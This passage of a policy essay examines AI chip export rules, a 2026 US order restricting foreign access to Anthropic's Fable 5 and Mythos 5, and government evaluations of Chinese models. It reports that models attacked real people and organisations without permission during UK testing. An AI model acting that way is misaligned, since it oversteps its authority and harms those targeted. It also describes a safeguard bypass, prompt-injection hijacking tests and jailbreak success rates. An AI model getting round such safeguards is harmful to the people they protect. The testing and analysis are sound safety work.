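How officials made the rule is weaker evidence. According to the bureau's press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted it, which is unusual for a technical export rule. The announcement also came days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over his relationship with the former Megaspeed executive. This suggests haste and political attention, but it doesn't show that officials invented the risk, and Congress had already been working on remote access for two years.

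China rejects the security argument altogether. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", and accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far. China's objection was predictable because it is the rule's target, but the complaint about reach is accurate as a description, since the American rule now governs whether a German company may rent out chips it already owns in Frankfurt.

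American policy towards China is also less absolute than Beijing's statement implies. A January 2026 rule set out how exporters could get licences to sell some advanced chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). The Chinese buyer must check its own customers and block unauthorised remote access. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and the exporter must show that American customers will not lose supply. The customer checks are a security condition that a Chinese company can meet by its conduct. The volume cap is harder to classify, because it limits China's total gain in computing power however well each buyer behaves.

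### Qatar and the 200,000 chips for American operators

One week after the bureau released the November rule, the government announced that it had agreed to authorise the sale of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-operated data centres in Qatar. Qatar already needed licences because the United States lists it in another country group, D:4, which covers missile-technology concerns.

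Under the security terms in the announcement, operators must control physical and remote access to the chips and check their customers' identities, which banks call "know your customer". The bureau will monitor compliance continuously. A company from any country could carry out these duties. The announcement does not mention a ban on Chinese equipment or any test of the models that will run on the chips, although the full agreement may contain more than the one-page press release.

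The chips are divided according to who owns the operator. Qatari companies share a limit half as high as the one for American operators, however well they guard the chips and keep records. Security could explain part of that difference, for the same reason as the American exemption in Malaysia, but the department puts more emphasis on commerce. It presents the agreement as a way to increase American semiconductor exports in the Gulf, and links it to an economic partnership of May 2025 that it values at $1.2 trillion or more, including investment in the United States. The announcement does not make investment a condition of receiving the chips, though a poorer country with equally secure data centres would have less to offer in such a negotiation.

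Officials say the security terms resemble those in earlier deals in the region. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

### Huawei equipment and the G42 deal

G42 had already accepted a much more explicit choice between the United States and China. It had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies, which worried American officials and members of Congress. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024 it had sold its investments in China.

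Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. The two companies worked with the American and Emirati governments to develop a binding assurance agreement on the secure and responsible development and use of AI, which both companies signed. The New York Times reported that the deal's security arrangement also included removing Chinese equipment from G42's operations.

This relationship therefore combined a safety condition (responsible use), a security condition (secure development) and a geopolitical alignment condition (the removal of Huawei equipment). Removing the equipment also had a reasonable security justification, since network equipment carries a data centre's traffic and its maker supplies the software updates. The sale of G42's Chinese investments is harder to justify on security grounds, because owning a small stake in a Chinese company gives that company no access to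 a server in Abu Dhabi. The sale made sense mainly as a signal of G42's geopolitical alignment, or as a way to reduce Beijing's influence over G42's owners.

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The Biden administration tried to replace such individual bargains with a general system. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025, extended chip licensing to the whole world, controlled model weights, and made exceptions for favoured places and companies. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and formally rescinded most of it in the November 2026 rule.

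Three of its main terms for data centres depended on headquarters and location:

| Term | Who could use it | What it allowed or required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favoured destinations | Buyers in places such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Chips under a licence exception, in some cases with a promise not to pass chips or rented computing power outside the group |
| Universal approval | Companies from the United States and certain allied or partner countries | Data centres almost anywhere, under a single authorisation |
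| National approval | Companies from any country outside the arms-embargo group | Data centres in specified places |

None of these three terms concerned a data centre's suppliers. A company in Tokyo could have met the first even if it used Huawei switches, while a company in Jakarta could not have met it even with no Chinese equipment. The G42 arrangement, by contrast, called for a change of suppliers, which G42 was at least able to make.

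The list of favoured destinations, which JD Supra reproduces, leaves out Singapore, so American officials had denied the country favoured status almost two years before the Megaspeed scandal. It also leaves out Poland, a NATO member that hosts American troops. Being an American ally was therefore not enough to get on the list, and the choice probably depended on whose export controls and chip industries mattered most to Washington.

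The two rules differ in the promise they require about rented computing power. For purchases above 253 million units of TPP (about 16,000 H100s), the buyer's certificate had to reach the bureau before the first shipment. Under the earlier rule, a data centre in Japan that gave this promise could not have rented the chips to any customer in Brazil. Under the November 2026 rule, it can, unless the customer is Chinese or from another D:5 country. The newer rule is much more permissive for nonaligned customers of an allied data centre, and more explicit about its real concern.

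### Beijing's objections to Nvidia chips

Chinese regulators have similarly cited security concerns about American chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with American limits on sales to China. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain possible backdoors that could let outsiders track the chips or shut them down, and to supply evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors.

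The summons took the form of a security condition, since the regulator asked about a property of the product. It was a weak test because the regulator published no standard by which Nvidia could prove the absence of a backdoor. The regulator's concern had some basis. American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips should be able to verify their location, and the regulator cited those calls. Location reporting helps American officials detect smuggling, but Chinese buyers see it as a channel through which a foreign government might watch their data centres. An accurate technical description of the feature would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about who should have control.

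Reuters reported in November 2025 that Chinese authorities had told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete were to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. This condition depends on a chip's origin, so Nvidia could not meet it by proving that its chips were secure, and it excludes British chips as well as American ones. It may serve security, since domestic chips are less exposed to American export orders, but it also guarantees customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

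Beijing has not applied its security objections consistently. In January 2026, after Washington had opened the way for sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200, Reuters reported first that Chinese customs officers had orders to keep the chip out, and two weeks later that the government had approved a first batch for import. Because the change came so quickly, bargaining or the needs of Chinese AI companies probably explain it better than any new technical finding.

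The dispute was still open in November 2026. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the remote-access rule without naming any. The American rule applies to data centres everywhere, while China's restrictions on foreign chips have so far applied to data centres inside China. Beijing's ban therefore does not stop a nonaligned government from buying Nvidia chips, but a government that buys them has to satisfy Washington about its Chinese customers.

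## How a safeguard weakness became a nationality rule in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government barred every foreigner from two AI models in response to a reported weakness in one model's safeguards. The ban included citizens of its closest allies and some of the developer's own engineers. It used the same body of law as the November rule on rented computing power, which requires a data centre to find out whether its customers are Chinese.

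### From release to shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic let a small group of companies use an early version of its Mythos model to defend their software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released two versions of a successor, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Chow (2026) explains in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that both rest on the same technology. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with restrictions on sensitive cybersecurity, biology and chemistry topics. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners.

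Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many probably harmless requests, so that a user who got past the edge of what they block would still be some way from anything dangerous. The American government and Britain's AI Security Institute were among those who tested the safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

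On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way round the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called the administration, and that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without providing details of the threat.

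The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. According to Fortune (2026), it required Anthropic to get government approval before offering either model to any user abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, with criminal and civil penalties for disobeying. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so by ten that evening it had switched both models off for everyone. Checking nationality at login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that other companies build such models into their own products, so an American firm's sales software might pass an Indian employee's question to Fable without anybody noticing.

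Access then returned in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | The public | A small group of trusted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US companies and federal agencies |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks under way about other partners |

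### Two accounts of the weakness

The Trump administration and Anthropic agree that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, but they disagree about how much this mattered. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the government's claim that the bypass unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos, the more advanced model. Anthropic replies that it exposed no ability unique to Mythos. In the company's tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI. If that is right, barring foreigners from Fable would not have kept this particular ability from Beijing.

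The public evidence favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from the company itself. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The government has published no technical case. Anthropic's account became somewhat less favourable to the company over time. On 12 June it wrote of a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but said every other model it tested could do the same.

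Officials also objected to how Anthropic behaved. One told FOX Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have imposed them if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything, and say its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

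Anthropic and the government already distrusted each other. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes speculation that the government was singling the company out. An official gave Axios a more neutral reason, saying that no other model reached the bar Mythos had set. Outsiders can't check this because nobody has published the bar.

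### Why the order sorted people by nationality

A criminal in Ohio could have exploited the bypass as easily as one in Minsk, but under the letter Anthropic needed a licence only to serve the one in Minsk. An order designed around the flaw would have required Anthropic to repair the model or withdraw it for everybody, which is roughly what officials had asked for by telephone a few hours earlier. When that request failed, they used export controls because these carried penalties and were the power available to them.

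Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One is a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company by letter that it needs a licence because an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

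This second ground concerns who the user is, so nationality had some relevance to the government's worry. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the worry had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but it finds no precedent for using these grounds to demand a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

The letter applied to foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" doctrine. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil can legally count as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving access to a Canadian programmer in Seattle on a temporary visa therefore counted as an export to Canada.

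It is doubtful that the doctrine covers a chatbot. Fable users get answers to their questions but never see the model's weights or source code. In June the department had not yet withdrawn its old advice that remote computing fell outside export law. The government's best reply is that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is unconvincing. Export rules don't count giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

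Rozenshtein (2026) was less sceptical than some other lawyers, calling the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order had not undergone interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

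The Harvard essay considers two alternatives to the law officials used, sanctions law and an older emergency order on technology supply chains, and argues that both fit even less well. Both also concern foreigners. Sanctions law reaches property in which a foreign national has an interest, and under the order, agencies decide who is a foreign adversary, so using either would probably have produced another rule about nationality. Just Security makes the related point that unless the government considers broader AI safety rules, the Commerce Department may have only private, one-off directives to use.

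The statute doesn't fully explain the letter's breadth, since the department could have limited it to users from China, Russia and the other countries in the regulation. But Axios reports that Anthropic was already keeping its models from foreign adversaries, so a narrower letter would have changed very little. The most likely explanation is that officials wanted the model withdrawn and had no direct way to order it. They may also simply have written the broadest letter they could in an afternoon.

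### What brought the models back

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the authorisation letter as covering these organisations "and their foreign national employees", as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff. Access now depended more on whether an employer was listed than on an employee's nationality. A Brazilian engineer could use Mythos at an approved American power company but not at a power company in São Paulo. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

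Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported bypass in more than 99 per cent of cases, though the classifier also interrupts more harmless coding work. Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic that Lutnick cited in return:

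- to look for security risks and deal with them
- to work with the government on standards for this release and later ones
- to report malicious activity

A developer from any country could make these promises. The government lifted a nationality rule in exchange for commitments about conduct, which is the best evidence that it was worried about the model's behaviour. A better classifier would not have mattered if the main aim had been to keep the technology from foreigners. The same facts also fit a less flattering explanation, that officials wanted a defiant company to cooperate and lifted the rule when it did. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, but he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

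Lutnick then described the result ambiguously. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) paraphrases his post on X as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Among AI researchers, alignment usually means getting a system to pursue the aims its designers intend. Alignment with US interests could mean only that Fable would no longer help somebody attack American networks, or it could mean that the model now favours American policy.

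The known commitments support the first reading. None of them concerns Fable's answers about Taiwan or whether its output favors one side in a trade dispute. But Lutnick described a repaired filter in terms of loyalty. A ministry in Jakarta that read only his post might well conclude that Washington had adjusted the model for its own benefit, and it couldn't rule this out because the detailed terms of the commitments remain secret.

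### Executive Order 14409 and the choice of "trusted partners"

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, a week before Fable's release, and officials reportedly told Anthropic that the release would be the order's first test case. As Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) describes it, the arrangement is supposed to work like this:

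1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified benchmark that measures a model's cyber capabilities, and set the score at which it becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer asks the government whether its model qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.
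5. The developer releases the model to those partners, and later, usually, to the public.

The public may wait much longer than 30 days because the partners get the model first. An earlier proposal set the government's period at 90 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

The benchmark is the closest thing to a safety condition in any of the American regimes described so far, since it measures what a model can do and could in principle be applied to any developer's model. But outsiders can't confirm that it is origin-neutral while both the test and the threshold are classified. The choice of partners is even less constrained, because the order gives its purposes as secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure but doesn't define a trusted partner. A Norwegian grid operator with excellent security might fit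 those purposes and still be rejected because of its nationality, and it would have no way of knowing which criterion officials had applied.

The order expressly says that it creates no mandatory licensing, but later events have made that hard to take at face value. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and shared their names with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch in early July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no company will treat a request as optional after what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same view in June. The first think tank is progressive and the second leans right, so the complaint is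 not simply partisan. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to a president exercising this power alone and in secret.

In July CNBC reported that the White House had begun deciding which organisations could get advanced models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays the claim that the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme, Daybreak, now need government approval. The report relies on two unnamed sources, and the White House says that participation is voluntary. But the report fits what both companies had already disclosed. Anthropic announced on 30 June that it was coordinating with the government to extend Mythos to more US and foreign partners.

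Officials showed companies the finished framework in early August but decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks", and does not clearly define either phrase. The review imposes security conditions that any developer could meet: keeping the model in a high-security environment, limiting its own employees' access and logging everyone who uses the model.

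The framework excludes open models. One practical reason is that nobody can recall downloaded copies. A Chinese open-weight model with the same cyber abilities as a covered model would therefore face no review, so the framework mainly burdens American developers and is not a way to exclude Chinese vendors.

### What allies could and could not get

The June order made no exception for allies. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) reports that Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, sought an exemption for British citizens and companies at the G7 summit in Évian that month, and that an American official said granting one would be "completely illogical". This evidence is thin, because Human Events is a partisan outlet and was repeating an unnamed official's remarks to the New York Post. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that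 European leaders who met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the summit did not discuss the order. The two accounts could both be true if Starmer raised it separately.

The official's logic is odd if the problem was a faulty safeguard. The fault would have been as dangerous in Manchester as it was in Chicago, yet the order permitted use by Americans. The refusal makes sense only as a way of keeping a technology inside the country, and the same official described the policy as "America making sure the technology is protected". Britain's testers had spent weeks helping to examine the safeguards, but this did not get British users access, and no change in Britain's policy towards China would have done so either.

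Christakis, a law professor, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Washington's order may have been a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a cyber risk, but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The quick reversal supports his view, as Fable came back to users everywhere within three weeks.

The position of allied governments under the permanent framework is less clear. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces represent one critic's view.

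If the framework forbids such sharing, an allied testing institute could lose the kind of early access that Britain's institute had to Fable. RUSI contrasts this secrecy with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets European officials demand access to a model but sets out their powers in public.

### Anthropic's own rule on Chinese ownership

In September 2025, nine months before the June order, Anthropic, which already refused to serve China, announced that it would also refuse organisations controlled by companies from China and other unsupported places, wherever those organisations operated. The ban covers any organisation that such companies own more than half of, directly or indirectly. A game studio in Singapore with a Chinese parent could no longer buy Claude, even if it used the model safely.

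One reason Anthropic gave was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, regardless of what their employees want. It also said that these companies' subsidiaries could use Claude to build things that end up serving the Chinese military, or distil Anthropic's models to advance their own AI and compete with technology companies from the United States and allied countries.

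The first two reasons are about security and have some force. A developer can partly address distillation by monitoring conduct, finding and closing accounts that send millions of systematic questions. But a determined rival can open new accounts, so a ban based on ownership may catch what monitoring misses. The wish to keep Chinese companies from competing is not a safety reason, though Anthropic deserves credit for stating it openly.

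Anthropic's ban and the June order are both geopolitical alignment conditions, but the order reached much further. The ban lets a French bank keep its access, along with any Chinese citizen who works there, while the June order left both without access. The ban is also more practical to apply, because business customers sign contracts and often have to disclose who owns them, whereas chatbot users don't show proof of nationality. A customer that Anthropic turns away can try another developer, but a company that defied the Commerce Department risked prosecution.

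### When a dangerous model justifies choosing its users

A good reply to much of this criticism is that some models are dangerous enough that a government should limit who uses them, even if every safeguard works. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Defenders need a version without heavy safeguards, and criminals would want the same version. Better classifiers don't solve this, so somebody has to choose the users, as Anthropic was doing before the government stepped in.

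The reply also supports some national preference. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs power stations, a government has reason to let its own operators fix them before anyone else looks for them. An American official told Axios that models at this level would have to go through the administration to make sure the country's national security apparatus was "hardened enough".

This justifies selecting users, but not necessarily by nationality. A list could admit a hospital because it runs important systems, protects its accounts and lets the developer check its logs. British and American hospitals often run the same software, so a flaw that a British hospital finds and reports gets fixed for both. Nationality is a crude substitute for such checks because it excludes British hospitals that would pass them while admitting American criminals. A nationality rule is most defensible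 for a few days in an emergency, when officials have no time to vet users.

The argument is much stronger for Mythos than for Fable. Anthropic built Fable for the general public and tried to remove the abilities that would justify a list. Whether its safeguards held or failed, there was little reason to bar foreigners while letting Americans keep using it.

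## What model evaluations can show about a vendor

If officials could reliably measure how a model behaves, they would have less reason to judge it by its developer's country. The US government already tests Chinese models at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Buyers can learn a lot about a particular model from the results, but the results are much less help against a deliberately hidden fault, which is one of the main fears behind excluding Chinese vendors.

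### How the centre tested DeepSeek

In September 2025 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The evaluators ran DeepSeek's weights on their own machines rather than through the company's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

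An agent is a model that can use tools such as email. A hijacking test gives an agent an ordinary job, such as sorting a mailbox, and measures how often it obeys a malicious instruction hidden in the material it has to read. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, obeyed the hidden instruction 12 times as often as those built on the American frontier models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that, in these tests, DeepSeek's V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48 per cent of attempts, and the leading American model in none.

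**Misuse.** The evaluators sent each model openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, which is wording meant to get round a model's refusals. R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of the requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

The evaluators asked the models 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and counted how often the answers repeated inaccurate or misleading claims made by the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American models.

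Commerce Secretary Lutnick concluded that the results show "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation can't support that conclusion, because it included models from only two countries. It didn't test any French or South Korean models, and American models are also foreign to a buyer in Nairobi.

### What the later evaluations measured

A requirement to refuse malicious requests would be a safety condition. A requirement to resist hijacking is mainly a security condition, because it protects the user's data from an outsider. Agreement with Chinese state narratives is closer to geopolitical alignment, for reasons discussed below. The centre has not measured all three every time:

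| Chinese model | Results published | Misuse (safety) | Hijacking (security) | State narratives (alignment) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3, with the British institute | July 2026 | In part | No | No |

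All five evaluations also measured cyber ability, which matters for safety because a model good at finding flaws can help an attacker. None of the published results includes a search for backdoors, meaning planted bad behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger.

The hijacking results changed greatly in nine months. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the evaluators took 31 publicly known attacks, chose the one that worked best against each model, and hid it in emails, calendar events and documents. They never hijacked GLM-5.2 this way. When they then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models they tested but not as long as the closed American ones. Anyone who decided in 2025 that Chinese models are easy to hijack would have had to revise that view by July 2026, but a rule based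 on origin would have stayed the same.

GLM-5.2 did less well on misuse. It refused most of a set of 30 malicious cyber requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software flaw, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. A limit on cyber ability that ignored where a model was made would therefore catch American models before Chinese ones. American developers can reply that they put filters around these models, and that the evaluators had turned those filters off to measure the most the models could do.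 Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

### Whether American models faced the same tests

The evaluators gave American models the same tasks, and did not design their methods only to embarrass Chinese companies. An earlier CAISI hijacking experiment used agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI (2026) also chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results, and reported that the model cost less than its nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. That result is awkward for a department that promotes American AI, so reporting it is some evidence that the evaluators were impartial.

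In the misuse and hijacking tests for GLM-5.2, however, the closed American models ran with their developers' extra filters switched on, and the Chinese models ran without any. The evaluators chose these versions because they are the ones people get. Anthropic's customers get the filters, while someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets only the model. The comparison is fair for a ministry that wants to know what it will have on the first day, though the ministry could later add filters of its own. It is less fair as a measure of how carefully each company trained its models.

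Eric Hartford, a developer of modified open-weight models, criticized the 2025 evaluation in a blog post called *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He objected that the government was treating DeepSeek as a security threat without finding malicious code, a backdoor or any theft of data in its models. He was right that weak resistance to attack is different from sabotage. But the hijacking result still mattered, because a ministry whose agent forwards its passwords to a criminal has a serious problem even if nobody in China intended it.

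The narrative test is the hardest to defend as neutral. American models answered the same questions, but all the questions were about China. The evaluators did not count how often any model repeated misleading claims by the American government. The president had told the centre in his AI Action Plan of July 2025 to study Chinese frontier models and possible "malign foreign influence". The evaluators also had a factual reason to study this because, as CEPA, a think tank that works on European security, explains, models need approval from China's internet regulator to operate there and must follow the Communist Party's rules on censorship and propaganda.

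A model may agree with Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points more often in one language than in another, so how much this matters to a buyer depends on the language they use. CAISI gave Kimi K2 Thinking a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of these talking points that a model agrees with when asked about them. The model scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and even less in Spanish and Arabic. A school in Singapore that teaches in Chinese therefore has more reason to worry than a tax office in Riyadh that works in Arabic.

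A Chinese developer could probably lower its score in a version for export, and other companies can also make this change. Perplexity, an American company, retrained DeepSeek R1 in early 2025 to answer questions the Chinese government censors. In that sense, the score measures conduct, which can be changed. But if an access regime used the score as an entry test, only one government's propaganda would count against a vendor. A fairer test would include questions about disputes involving many governments, including the US government, and grade the answers for accuracy.

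On broader questions, models from different countries sometimes show similar political behaviour. *Hawkish AI?*, by Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan, gave models more than 400 international crises and recorded whether they preferred to escalate. DeepSeek's preferences resembled those of another Chinese model, Qwen2, but also those of Google's Gemini and a small version of Meta's Llama. All four were more hawkish than OpenAI's GPT-4o.

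None of the centre's published evaluations sets a pass mark, so no Chinese model has failed any of them. The classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 does have a threshold, but foreign governments aren't allowed to see the scores, so they can't use them.

Publication is also uneven, with American models appearing in these reports as comparisons for Chinese ones. The centre's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that these did not provide for public transparency about the testing. A health ministry can therefore read 21 pages on the strengths and faults of GLM-5.2 but may find no equivalent government report on the American model it is considering.

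Britain's AISI has published unflattering findings about American models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* describes 19 occasions on which Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol attacked real people and organisations without permission during testing, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. Such attacks are much more alarming than a failure to refuse enough requests, and it would be strange for an access regime to treat these two models as safe because their developers are American.

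Differences between vendors from the same country can also be large. The American and British institutes helped analyse a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attackers hijacked every model at least once. Attacks succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a seventeenfold difference between two American models. A buyer who chose by country alone would have missed this difference. The contest used different attacks from the DeepSeek evaluation, so the ratios aren't directly comparable.

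### New names for the safety institutes

The bodies that run these tests have changed their names and some of their work. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

The American AI Safety Institute was renamed next. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on a draft announcement that kept "safety" in the name and left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. In June 2025 Lutnick chose the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". People who think Washington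 now uses security as a pretext against Chinese companies make much the same complaint about him.

Related bodies also dropped the word "safety" from their names. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States, Britain, Kenya, Singapore and others launched in November 2024, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The National (2026) reports that the American institute's consortium, which started with about 200 industry partners, later changed its name too. After the order on "Super Intelligence", the American centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

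Much of the testing continued after the 2025 change, which Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. The American centre still makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also still works with its British counterpart, as the Kimi K3 assessment shows. According to NIST, it has also agreed to help the federal government evaluate AI when buying it.

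The centre's new tasks matter more than its new names. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists checking "adversaries'" systems for backdoors and foreign influence, but does not list the same checks for American systems. The centre must also guard against foreign regulation of American technology that it considers burdensome, and work to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. These tasks do not make its measurements wrong, and GLM-5.2's good results on hijacking suggest that the evaluators report what they find. But a foreign government has reason to want a second opinion from a tester that does not also have to promote one country's industry.

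### Behaviour that appears only under a trigger

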